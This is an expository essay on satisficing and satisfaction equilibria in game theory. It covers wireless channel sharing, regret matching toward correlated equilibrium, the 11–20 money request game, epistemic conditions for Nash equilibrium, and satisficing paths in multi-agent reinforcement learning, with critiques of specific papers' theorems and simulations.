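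A network can also limit power by charging users for it. But Promponas, in *Rethinking Power Control in Wireless Networks*, objects that engineers would have to design separate prices for each kind of resource and network, and that users would still try to get the best possible service.

### When not everyone can be satisfied

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose one of two channels, and each is satisfied only if no one else uses the same channel. There are two satisfaction equilibria, in which they choose different channels. If Carol joins with the same requirement, there are none, because at least two users must share a channel.

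*Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium* (Goonewardena, Perlaza and colleagues, 2016) extended the definition to such cases. In a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, some players may be unsatisfied, but only if none of their actions would satisfy them. If Ann has channel 1 to herself while Bob and Carol share channel 2, the arrangement is a generalised equilibrium, because Bob or Carol could only move to Ann's channel and share with her instead. If all three are on channel 1, the arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could move to channel 2 and be alone.

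Finding a generalised equilibrium with a given number of satisfied players is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large network. But Goonewardena and colleagues found classes of games in which players reach a generalised equilibrium efficiently through satisfaction response, where an unsatisfied player switches to an action that would satisfy them, if there is one.

Under the simpler rule of staying when satisfied and otherwise choosing at random, a device needs only one bit of information per round. But the rule can fail even when everyone could be satisfied. In Perlaza and colleagues' simulation, the second transmitter was satisfied at full power whatever the first one did. If it tried full power, it stayed there, and the first transmitter could no longer reach its minimum. This happened in about 30 per cent of runs. When the rule did succeed, it usually took fewer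 than 20 rounds.

Perlaza and colleagues state that the rule always succeeds if there is a satisfaction equilibrium and every player can find a satisfying action whatever the others do. White and colleagues found the published claims about convergence somewhat unclear. These conditions are not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose Carol is satisfied at either high or low power. When she uses low power, Ann and Bob are satisfied on any channel. When she uses high power, Ann is satisfied only on the same channel as Bob, and Bob only on a different one. If Carol starts at high power, she never changes, and Ann and Bob keep switching channels forever. The proof relies on the players eventually trying every combination of actions, but satisfied players stop changing their actions.

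### Maximising the chance of being satisfied

White and colleagues combined satisfaction games with Aumann's theory in what they call Bayesian satisfaction. They give a player a payoff of 1 for being satisfied and 0 otherwise. A player's expected payoff is then the probability of being satisfied, and the usual definition of correlated equilibrium applies. Once told their own part, no player can raise that probability by choosing a different action. In symbols, for every part *a* and every alternative *a*′,

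Pr(*a*′ satisfies player *i* | *i*'s part is *a*) ≤ Pr(*a* satisfies player *i* | *i*'s part is *a*).

The game with Ann, Bob and two channels has these payoffs:

| | Bob: channel 1 | Bob: channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: channel 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: channel 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin to choose a channel. Bob is on each channel half the time, so Ann is satisfied with probability one half whichever she uses, and she would gain nothing by switching. The same is true of Bob, so the coin tosses form a correlated equilibrium. They do not form a generalised satisfaction equilibrium, because whenever both choose the same channel, either could be satisfied by moving.

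A coordinator could do much better by tossing one coin to decide who gets channel 1 and who gets channel 2, which would always satisfy both. The separate coin tosses are the worst correlated equilibrium in this game, because if Ann's chance of being alone on her channel were below one half, she could raise it above one half by switching. A correlated equilibrium therefore guarantees only that no player can improve their chances by changing only their own choice, and it need not give anyone the highest chance the game allows.

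Its main advantage is that it exists in every game with finitely many players and actions. Suppose there are two channels, and Ann wants to be on Bob's channel while Bob wants to avoid hers. Whichever channels they choose, exactly one of them is unsatisfied and could become satisfied by switching, so no combination of channels is a generalised equilibrium. But if both choose by tossing a coin, each is satisfied half the time and neither can improve on this alone.

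White and colleagues use "Bayesian" in Aumann's sense, but the word already had another use in this literature. Goonewardena and colleagues introduced Bayesian games in satisfaction form in *Generalized Satisfaction Equilibrium for Service-Level Provisioning in Wireless Networks*, a longer treatment of their concept. The term "Bayesian game" normally refers to the games Harsanyi studied, in which players have private information about payoffs.

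### A gap in the main theorem

White and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that every generalised satisfaction equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium of the game with payoffs of 1 and 0. Under their definition, such an equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which each player is satisfied with probability either 1 or 0.

Suppose Ann and Bob each want a channel to themselves, but both are certain to be on channel 1. Both are satisfied with probability 0, so this is a generalised equilibrium under the definition. But Ann would certainly be satisfied if she moved to channel 2, and so would Bob if he moved instead. This is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, and the theorem is false as stated.

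The error in the proof concerns the unsatisfied players. According to the proof, the condition for a correlated equilibrium "holds trivially" for them because their probability of satisfaction is zero. But the condition compares this probability with their probability of satisfaction under other actions, so it holds only if those probabilities are also zero.

The original definition for combinations of actions chosen without randomising, which White and colleagues quote earlier in the paper, avoids this problem by requiring that an unsatisfied player have no satisfying action. The theorem holds if the same requirement applies to every joint action that has positive probability. Satisfied players then already have a probability of 1 of being satisfied, and unsatisfied players cannot raise theirs above 0. A weaker requirement would not be enough, because a player who sometimes had a satisfying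 alternative would gain by taking it.

With this repair, a generalised equilibrium that involves chance is a lottery among ordinary generalised equilibria that satisfy the same players. The converse of the theorem still fails, as the separate coin tosses show.

### Learning from regret

Devices without information about each other's requirements cannot calculate a correlated equilibrium in advance. However, Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) that players can approach the set of correlated equilibria by playing repeatedly and responding to regret. Their procedure, regret matching, has four steps. Suppose Ann used channel 1 in the last round.

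1. She looks back at every round so far in which she used channel 1.
2. For each of these rounds, she works out what channel 2 would have brought her if Bob had done the same as before.
3. She subtracts what she actually got in these rounds from what channel 2 would have brought, and divides by the total number of rounds played. If the result is positive, it is her regret for not having used channel 2. Otherwise her regret is zero.
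4. She switches to channel 2 with a probability proportional to her regret, and otherwise stays on channel 1.

Suppose Ann wants to be alone and has used channel 1 in six of ten rounds, and Bob was there in four of those six. In those six rounds she was satisfied twice, but she would have been satisfied four times on channel 2, so her regret is (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2. She divides this by a fixed number to get her probability of switching. The number must be large enough that she always has some chance of staying. If it is 4, she switches with probability 0.05. With more than two channels, she would calculate a separate regret for each alternative.

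Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all the players do this, the frequencies of their joint actions converge, with probability 1, to the set of correlated equilibria. To see the connection, let *z*(*j*, *b*) be the share of rounds in which Ann chose *j* and Bob chose *b*, and let *u* be her payoff. Before any negative value is replaced by zero, her regret for not having played *k* instead of *j* is

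Σ *z*(*j*, *b*) · [*u*(*k*, *b*) − *u*(*j*, *b*)], where the sum runs over Bob's actions *b*.

If this sum is zero or negative for every *j* and *k*, the frequencies meet Ann's condition for a correlated equilibrium. The frequencies therefore approach the set of correlated equilibria exactly when all regrets fall to zero. The difficult part of the proof is showing that regret matching makes all regrets fall to zero.

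The theorem does not guarantee that the frequencies settle down. They either converge to a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, or repeatedly leave the set of correlated equilibria by smaller and smaller distances.

Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from a common prior and from rationality at every state. Regret matching requires neither. Ann must know her own payoffs and Bob's past actions, but she does not need to know his payoffs or believe that he is rational. She gives some probability to every action that would have done better, not only to the best response to his past behaviour. The players' choices can still become correlated because they all respond to the same history.

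In a radio network, a device may not know what the others did. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a version for players who know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received. Ann cannot tell how channel 2 would have done in the rounds when she used channel 1, so she estimates this from the rounds when she used channel 2. If she has been three times as likely to use channel 1, each success on channel 2 counts three times. She must also sometimes try actions at random, or she might never learn that a neglected channel had become free.

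### Twenty devices and ten channels

White and colleagues compared both versions of regret matching with older methods in a simulated network. Each of 20 agents connected to one of ten resources and needed a certain amount of capacity. If several agents chose the same resource, it served them in random order until it could not meet the next agent's demand. White and colleagues repeated the test with 30 agents and averaged the results of 250 runs for each method.

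| Method | What an agent must know | Equilibrium, 20 agents | Agents satisfied | Equilibrium, 30 agents | Agents satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay if satisfied, otherwise explore (two versions) | Whether it is satisfied | 9.5% and 16.5% | 63–66% | 12% and 36% | 35–36% |
| Satisfaction response (three versions) | Which actions would satisfy it | 11% | 63–65% | 16–36% | 36% |
| Regret matching from own results | Whether it is satisfied | 73% | 75% | 52% | 38% |
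| Regret matching | Which actions would satisfy it | 96% | 75% | 76% | 41% |

Full regret matching reached an equilibrium far more often than the older methods, but it needs more information than the first of them. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that require only information about whether the agent is satisfied, and regret matching does better there too, though by a smaller margin.

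The two rules differ much less in the share of agents they satisfy than in how often they reach equilibrium. On average, the 20 agents together needed about 71 units of capacity and the network had 59, so in a typical run some agents could not be satisfied. Under the first rule, an unsatisfied agent keeps moving even if no resource can satisfy it, and so may never settle. Under regret matching, such an agent has nothing to regret and stays where it is, which partly explains the high rate of equilibrium.

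In some games this is a disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma where each player needs a payoff of at least 2, Ann is satisfied exactly when Bob cooperates, whatever she does herself. She therefore never has any regret, and under regret matching she repeats her first action forever. The same is true of Bob. If they choose their first actions by tossing coins, both are satisfied in only one case out of four, yet all four outcomes are generalised satisfaction equilibria. The simpler rule of staying when satisfied always brings the two players to mutual cooperation.

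Some details of the simulations are also unclear. The paper's text gives 5,000 rounds per run, but the captions of the results give 25,000. White and colleagues drew the capacities at random between 0 and 10, so the average across 250 different networks should be very close to 5. The reported averages are 5.87 in the test with 20 agents and 3.98 in the test with 30, which suggests that each test used a single network. If so, the results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on other networks. The two tests also differed in average capacity as well as in the number of agents.

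In a more realistic simulation, 100 users chose among ten base stations, five WiFi and five LTE. When each user needed 1.5 megabits per second, both versions of regret matching satisfied everyone, though the version that uses only a user's own results took longer. When each user needed 2.2 megabits per second, full regret matching settled with 52 users satisfied, and the other 48 could not have done better by switching stations.

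### Have the players stopped maximising?

Simon's satisficer stops looking once an option is good enough. In Bayesian satisfaction, however, a user who is satisfied 60 per cent of the time on one channel must switch if another channel would raise this to 61 per cent. The players still maximise an expected payoff and only the payoff has changed, so Aumann's 1987 theorem applies to them unchanged. White and colleagues have therefore relaxed the usual assumption about what players want but kept the assumption that they are rational.

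The change in payoffs can still change behaviour a lot. Suppose that a user needs 2 megabits per second. One channel always provides 1.9, and another provides 2 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A user who maximises the probability of satisfaction chooses the second channel. This makes sense if the application doesn't work at all below 2 megabits per second, but not if it works only slightly worse at 1.9.

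An earlier idea from Perlaza and colleagues is closer to Simon's. In an epsilon-satisfaction equilibrium, each player accepts any probability of being satisfied that is at least 1 − ε, even if a higher one is available. Suppose that Ann and Bob each want to be alone on a channel and would accept a probability of 0.6. Ann uses channel 1 with probability 0.8, and Bob independently uses channel 2 with probability 0.7. Each is alone with probability (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62, which is enough for both. Ann could raise her probability to 0.7 by always using channel 1, so this is not a correlated equilibrium, but she has no reason to look for the improvement. These players do depart from Aumann's assumption of rationality, as do players who follow the rule of staying when satisfied.

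A later paper, *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (White, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024), keeps the version in which a player maximises the probability of reaching a minimum payoff. It applies this rule to the follower in games where a leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds. In simulations with random payoffs, leaders did better on average against such followers than against payoff-maximising ones. The paper also tries regret matching in ordinary leader–follower games, with mixed results, and leaves its use with satisficing followers to future research.

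The paper states in general terms that a satisficing follower never leaves the leader worse off, but proves this only for leaders who do not randomise. Against such a leader, the follower's best response either reaches the minimum or, if no action does, is as acceptable as any other. A satisficing follower is therefore willing to do anything a maximising follower would do, and perhaps other things as well. The proof also assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. A follower who chose at random among satisfying actions could leave the leader worse off.

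A small example shows that the general proposition is false if the leader can randomise. Suppose a network operator decides how often to be generous, and a user then accepts or declines its service. The operator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | User: accept | User: decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator: generous** | 0, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **Operator: stingy** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the operator commits to being generous one time in ten, a user who maximises the expected payoff gets 1 on average from either choice. Ties are broken in the operator's favour, so the user accepts and the operator's expected payoff is 0.9. A user who needs at least 1 gets it only one time in ten by accepting, but always by declining. This user accepts only if the operator is certain to be generous, and the operator then gets nothing.

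## The 11–20 game: players who choose one of their best few actions

In work revised in April 2026, the economists Bary Pradelski and Bassel Tarbush model players who accept any of their best few actions, given what the others do. Their threshold is a rank, whereas a satisficing user of a radio network accepts any payoff above a fixed level.

The difference matters in a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to study level-k reasoning (*The 11–20 Money Request Game*, 2012). Ann and Bob each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without seeing the other's request. Each receives the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

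The game has no Nash equilibrium without randomising. If Bob asks for 12 or more, Ann's best response is to ask for one less. If he asks for 11, she cannot undercut him, so she should ask for 20. Ann and Bob cannot both undercut each other, so in an equilibrium one of them would have to ask for 20 while the other asks for 11. But the player asking for 11 would do better by asking for 19.

### Ranking the replies

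Give each of Ann's actions a rank equal to one plus the number of her actions that would pay her strictly more, if Bob's action stayed the same. A joint action *a* is a **k**-satisficing equilibrium if

rankᵢ(*a*) ≤ *k*ᵢ for every player *i*.

When every *k*ᵢ is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium without randomising. Raising any *k*ᵢ can add equilibria but never removes one.

In the 11–20 game, a player's two best replies are as follows.

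| The other player asks for | Best reply | Second-best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19, which pays 39 | 20, which pays 20 |
| *x*, from 12 to 19 | *x* − 1, which pays *x* + 19 | 20, which pays 20 |
| 11 | 20, which pays 20 | 19, which pays 19 |

Suppose *k* is 2 for both players. Asking for 20 is always one of the two best replies, so (20, 20) is an equilibrium. If Ann asks for less than 20 in equilibrium, she either undercuts Bob by one or answers 11 with 19. If she undercuts him, his request is one above hers, which is among his two best replies only if it is 20, so she asks for 19. She can't be answering 11 with 19, because Bob's two best replies to 19 are 18 and 20. The only equilibria are therefore (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19). There are eight when *k* is 3, and 15 when it is 4.

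People may choose a second-best action because they consider only some of their options, or because they prefer to leave things as they are. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that someone may also do so to avoid looking greedy. Salvador Barberà and colleagues showed that choices alone cannot distinguish many of these explanations from a simple rule of choosing among the top *k* options. Pradelski and Tarbush therefore take the rule as given.

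### What students asked for

Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play the game once for money. None had studied game theory. The table compares their requests with the game's symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium. The last column shows what each request would have earned on average against a randomly chosen student.

| Request | Mixed equilibrium | Students | Average payoff against the students |
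|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

With *k* = 2, satisficing equilibrium fits these choices badly. Only 18 per cent of the students asked for 19 or 20. If we pair students at random, about 2 per cent of the pairs are in equilibrium, compared with 3 per cent if everyone had picked a number at random. With *k* = 4, 54 per cent of the pairs are in equilibrium, compared with 15 per cent for random choices, but a player's fourth-best reply then counts as satisficing.

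The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the students could not see the other player's request. Against the group as a whole, 17 was the best request, followed by 16 and 18, and 68 per cent of the students chose one of these three. This does not show that they were satisficing, because almost all the students who asked for 17, 18 or 19 explained that they had started at 20 and undercut in a few steps, though fewer of those who chose 17 gave this explanation.

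Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found that people still reasoned only a few steps when they repeated the game. Under time pressure, play moved closer to the mixed equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence. They argue that high requests became less attractive. If satisficing were a shortcut for people in a hurry, we might have expected more of them to request the safe 20.

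### Falling short by a fixed amount

An older way to relax Nash equilibrium limits how much each player can lose by not choosing their best action. In an epsilon-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a fixed amount ε by changing only their own action. Roy Radner's 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* applied the idea to firms that compete in the same market a known number of times. If the firms accept payoffs close to those from their best responses, they can collude for long periods, although backward induction would normally rule this out.

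In the 11–20 game, the lowest requests come closest to equilibrium. If Ann asks for 11 and Bob for 12, Ann receives 31, the most she can get against 12. Bob receives 12, which is 8 less than he would have got by asking for 20. In every other pair of requests, except the same pair with the players reversed, at least one player loses more than 8. When ε reaches 9, (11, 11) is also an epsilon-equilibrium.

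At (20, 20), by contrast, each player gets 19 shekels less than the 39 they would have received by asking for 19. An ε of 19 allows this pair, but it also allows every other pair in which the requests are equal or differ by one.

The two approaches agree in the Halving game, which Pradelski and Tarbush devised. Two players each request 1 to 10 marbles and normally receive them, with two exceptions:

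- If one player requests half the other's number, rounded down, that player gets 11 marbles and the other gets none.
- If one player requests 1 and the other more than 5, the player who requested more gets only 4.

With *k* = 2, the only equilibrium is for both players to request 10. Each gets 10 marbles but could get 11 by switching to 5. (10, 10) is also the only epsilon-equilibrium when ε is 1. Level-k reasoning instead predicts that anyone at level 2 or above will request 5 or less, so an experiment with this game could distinguish between the theories.

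A player who chooses a second-best reply gives up one marble in the Halving game and 19 shekels at (20, 20) in the 11–20 game, but both replies count as rank 2. Someone who cares about money is unlikely to treat the two losses alike.

But ranking requires no judgement about how large a loss is tolerable, and its predictions often stay the same when the stakes change. If the bonus in the 11–20 game were 5 shekels or 500 instead of 20, the equilibria for *k* = 2 would be the same three pairs. The epsilon-equilibria are more sensitive to the stakes. With a bonus of 5, the smallest ε that allows any equilibrium without randomising is 3, and it allows the pairs of consecutive numbers from 16 and 17 up to 19 and 20.

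But how much the concept rules out depends on how many actions there are. In Chicken, each driver has only two, so *k* = 2 allows every outcome, including a crash. Pradelski and Tarbush know of no data that would test their concept properly, partly because most laboratory games offer too few actions. With *k* = 2, the concept would fail such a test if Bob always made the same request and Ann, choosing from the same ten options, answered with three different ones, because no strict ranking of her options could put all three in her top two.

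In the Traveller's Dilemma, satisficing equilibrium allows too many outcomes to give a useful prediction. Two players each request 2 to 11 dollars. If the requests differ, the player with the lower request receives that amount plus 2 dollars, and the other receives the same amount minus 2 dollars. The only Nash equilibrium without randomising is for both to request 2, but people in experiments tend to choose large numbers. With *k* = 2, any pair of equal requests is an equilibrium, including both (2, 2) and (11, 11). Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that they would need a further theory of which equilibrium people select.

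### How often equilibria exist

To find how common equilibria are, suppose we draw games at random, with every ranking of a player's actions equally likely. Player *i* has *m*ᵢ actions. A joint action is a Nash equilibrium if each player's action is their best response to the others' actions, which has probability 1/*m*₁ × 1/*m*₂ × … × 1/*m*ₙ. There are *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ joint actions, so on average a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium without randomising. With many players, the number of these equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37 per cent of games (1/*e*) have none and 63 per cent have at least one.

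If any one of the *n* players may choose a second-best action while the rest still choose their best, the average number of equilibria rises from 1 to *n* + 1, and the chance of having none falls to about *e*^−(*n*+1). Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the share of games without such an equilibrium shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. If we name the player in advance, the average is only 2, and about 86 per cent of games have an equilibrium.

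The result concerns large groups. When each player has two actions, the general bound in the proof allows an error of up to 34 percentage points with 20 players, but only about 0.1 points with 30. In these games a player's second-best action is also their worst, so the theorem guarantees only that all players but one choose their best action, and the remaining player may choose either action.

Satisficing equilibria are still a small share of all joint actions in large games. A random game has *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ satisficing equilibria on average. If ten players have ten actions each and *k* is 2 for everyone, the average is 1,024 out of ten billion joint actions.

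Some games have no equilibrium of this kind. If no player has more actions than there are players, a game can have no combination of actions at which everyone avoids their worst reply. This is true of the two radio users when Ann wants to share Bob's channel and Bob wants to avoid hers. With two players and ten actions each, some games have no equilibrium when *k* is 5 for both, but every game has one when *k* is 6.

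Unlike randomly drawn games, many real games have a structure that helps ensure a **k**-satisficing equilibrium exists. Suppose a single ranking of all the joint actions approximately describes everyone's incentives, in that no player ranks an action *k*ᵢ or more places lower among their own options than the common ranking does. Then the joint action at the top of the common ranking is a **k**-satisficing equilibrium, because no player can move to anything higher on that ranking, so each player's action has rank *k*ᵢ or better in their own view.

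Pradelski and Tarbush give the example of firms choosing among production processes, which prefer those whose inputs are in less demand. If that is all they care about, the common ranking is exact and there is a Nash equilibrium in which no firm randomises. If each firm also likes to use the same process as a particular competitor when demand for the inputs is otherwise equal, such an equilibrium may no longer exist, but an equilibrium with *k* = 2 still does.

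Players can also find these equilibria by trial and error. Suppose each player reconsiders at random moments. If anything has changed since they last did so, they pick one of their top *k* replies to the current actions. Otherwise, they keep their action. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that when every *k*ᵢ is at least 2 and the number of actions is bounded, this process reaches a **k**-satisficing equilibrium in nearly all large games. It also reaches one in the 11–20 game with *k* = 2, because 20 is always one of the two best replies.

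### What players must know to reach a Nash equilibrium

The players in this process see each other's actions. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines how much knowledge an equilibrium requires when people choose only once. Its simplest result is that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others are doing, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition.

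The players don't need to know anything beyond this. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a coordination game like the one in which Ann and Bob choose between the park, where meeting gives each of them 3, and the station, where it gives each of them 1. Suppose there are six equally likely states.

| State | Ann goes to | Bob goes to | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
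| 1 | station | station | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | station | station | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | station | station | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | park | station | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | station | park | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | park | park | 4 | 5 |

In state 1, Ann knows that Bob is going to the station, and he knows that she is. Both are rational to go there, so they are in equilibrium. But Ann thinks the state may be 2, where Bob thinks she is equally likely to be at the station or the park. In that state he expects 0.5 from the station and 1.5 from the park, yet he goes to the station. Ann therefore thinks there is a one-half chance that Bob is irrational, and by the same reasoning with state 3, he thinks the same about her. Their rationality is therefore not mutual knowledge, so it can't be common knowledge either.

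This does not contradict Aumann's 1987 result. As Halpern and Moses explain, that result implies that players with common knowledge of rationality can reach any Nash equilibrium, not that they need that knowledge to reach one.

### Knowing beliefs instead of actions

Players usually do not know what the others will do, only how likely various actions are. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probabilities for the others' actions a conjecture, and they interpret a mixed strategy as a conjecture, as Aumann did in 1987. They prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the conjectures are all mutual knowledge, where knowing something means assigning it probability 1.

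For the proof, suppose Bob thinks Ann may ask for 17 in the 11–20 game. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows she is rational, so 17 must be a best response to her conjecture. The same is true of every other request he thinks she may make. Ann can reason the same way about Bob. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, so the two conjectures form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

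The proof requires Bob to know that Ann is rational, but it doesn't require Ann to know that he knows this, so common knowledge of rationality is not among the conditions.

If Ann and Bob hold the same conjecture, the theorem implies that it is the mixed equilibrium in the table of students' requests. That equilibrium gives 15 and 16 a total probability of one half, but only 7 per cent of the students asked for either number. The students had little chance to learn what the others believed, so the condition that players know each other's conjectures probably failed, whether or not they were rational.

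Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others think is a strong assumption, but they describe cases where it could hold. For example, a car buyer may have seen the statistics a salesman uses to form his expectations about customers. She then knows his conjecture about her, though he may not know that she does.

### Three players or more

With three or more players, Ann and Bob may hold different beliefs about Carol, or Carol may think that their actions are linked. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case still assumes mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, and also assumes a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. All the other players then hold the same belief about what each player will do, and these shared beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

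The agreement follows by the same reasoning as Aumann's 1976 theorem. Common knowledge of the conjectures also makes the players' actions independent. Ann has the same conjecture about the others at every state in the smallest public event, whatever she does there, so her action carries no information about theirs.

One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows that mutual knowledge of conjectures is not enough. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they don't. Carol can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays 3 if she is right and nothing otherwise.

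In the game's only Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob are each equally likely to show either side, so a match has probability one half. The bet is then worth 1.5, and Carol takes the certain 2. But Aumann and Brandenburger construct a state in which Carol's information leads her to put the chance of a match at three quarters, so she values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. Ann and Bob still see an even chance, and all three know each other's conjectures. They have a common prior, and their rationality is common knowledge, but they are not in a Nash equilibrium.

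A longer version of the example gives the same result with knowledge of the conjectures to any finite number of levels. Common knowledge of the conjectures would rule out this disagreement, but only with a common prior, so both are necessary.

These stronger conditions often imply common knowledge of rationality. Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, showed that it follows from Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions when there is no uncertainty about the payoffs. If payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge, everyone can check that each action anyone expects is a best response, and everyone knows the others can check it too. The argument does not apply to two players whose conjectures are only mutual knowledge.

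Dekel and Gul are not satisfied with such justifications of Nash equilibrium, partly because they doubt the common prior. For three or more players, the theorem requires a common prior and common knowledge of what everyone believes, which are strong assumptions about people who may never have met.

### What satisficing players must know

Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result carries over almost unchanged to satisficing players. If each player knows the others' actions and chooses one of their top *k*ᵢ replies to them, the joint action is a **k**-satisficing equilibrium. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or whether the others maximise or satisfice.

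Suppose Ann and Bob both announce that they will ask for 20. If Ann maximises, she will want to switch to 19. If she accepts either of her two best replies, she has no reason to switch, and she need not wonder why Bob asked for 20.

The result follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not cover the students in Tel Aviv, who had to choose without knowing the other player's request. To cover them, a theory of satisficing would need a result like Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem about conjectures. Pradelski and Tarbush leave mixed strategies and beliefs about beliefs to future research.

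Such an extension would probably be less simple than ranks alone, because a player who is unsure of the other's request has to compare gambles, and the order of the outcomes is not enough for that. Against the Tel Aviv students, 17 was a better request than 20 only because the bonus was large. With a bonus of 5 shekels, 17 would have earned 18.5 on average, and 20 would have been the best request.

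## AI agents that learn by playing each other

Aumann assumes that players know a great deal before their first move. AI agents may be able to learn this from experience instead, because they can often play the same game thousands of times. For example, regret matching is a learning rule that leads players towards correlated equilibrium.

Learning is harder when several agents learn at once, because each adapts to others that are also changing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists five standard goals for such agents. They should settle on a fixed strategy when they all use the same method, respond optimally to opponents whose strategies never change, reach an equilibrium, never get less than their equilibrium payoff, and do well as a group. No existing algorithm achieves all five in every game.

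### Keep a best response, otherwise explore

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards or costs which actions work. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) studies agents that observe their own actions and costs but not the actions of other agents. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent keeps its policy if no alternative would do noticeably better against the other agents' current policies. Otherwise, it may try a different one. Yongacoglu and his co-authors call this satisficing, though their standard is much more demanding than the one Simon had in mind.

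A satisficing path is a sequence of joint strategies in which a player who is already playing a best response does not change strategy at the next step. The other players may switch to anything, including something worse. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the strategy of player *i* at step *t*, the condition is

if *x*ᵢ(*t*) is a best response to *x*₋ᵢ(*t*), then *x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*).

Matching pennies shows how such a path can reach an equilibrium. Ann gets 1 if the two coins match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

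| Step | Ann shows heads | Bob shows heads | Ann's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff | Who could do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | always | 1 | 0 | Bob |
| 2 | always | with probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | both |
| 3 | with probability 0.5 | with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

At step 1 Ann has to keep her strategy, but Bob may change his. Once he shows heads with probability 0.4, she would do better with tails and he would do better by always showing tails. Both may now change, so both can switch to showing heads half the time, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

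If Bob had switched to his best response instead, he would have shown tails. Ann would have followed him to tails, he would have gone back to heads, and the cycle would have continued. Moving straight to half-half would not have worked either. Every strategy would then have given Ann 0.5, so she would have had no reason to leave heads, and Bob would have wanted to switch to tails again.

The last step lowers Bob's payoff from 0.6 to 0.5, and a loss like this is unavoidable. While one player is at half-half, the other is indifferent and has to keep the same strategy, so both must reach the equilibrium in the same step. Just before that step, neither was at half-half, so one of them was earning more than 0.5 and has to drop to 0.5. Agents that change strategy only when this raises their reward can never take that step.

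### A path always exists, but who finds it?

The 2021 paper proved that satisficing paths to equilibrium exist in all two-player games and in symmetric games with any number of players. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to every game in which finitely many players choose simultaneously from finitely many actions. From any starting point, some satisficing path reaches a Nash equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are players.

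At each step, the proof changes the dissatisfied players' strategies so that they all stay dissatisfied and at least one more player becomes dissatisfied too. If everyone ends up dissatisfied, they can all switch to an equilibrium. The process can also stop earlier, when no change that keeps these players dissatisfied would make any of the others dissatisfied. The proof then holds the satisfied players' strategies fixed. The dissatisfied players now face a smaller game, which has an equilibrium of its own, and they move there. The satisfied players remain satisfied because they were satisfied at points arbitrarily close to that equilibrium, and payoffs change continuously with the strategies.

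The proof does not give agents a procedure they could follow, because somebody who knows the whole game chooses each change, and the final jump requires computing an equilibrium, which can take prohibitively long in large games. Agents that explore at random might find a path, but they would almost never hit exactly half-half. In practice they need some tolerance, so that a nearly optimal strategy counts as a best response. Yongacoglu and colleagues do not know whether their theorem holds with even a small tolerance, because more players are then satisfied and fewer are free to change strategy. They also left open the case of three or more players in games where the situation changes from round to round.

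For symmetric games, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm. The agents choose from a finite grid of policies and hold them fixed long enough to measure how well they work. An agent whose policy is close enough to the best keeps it, and a dissatisfied one sometimes picks another at random. If all the agents do this, they reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but it may take a long time. Suppose each agent has two actions and a grid of eleven probabilities, and only one combination is an equilibrium. If two dissatisfied agents pick at random, their chance of finding it on each try is 1 in 121. With ten agents, the chance is about 1 in 26 billion.

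The guarantee requires all the agents to run the same algorithm, but none of them has to know the others' payoffs or think about their rationality. A shared algorithm is easy to arrange when one company designs all the agents, but much harder when competing companies design them.

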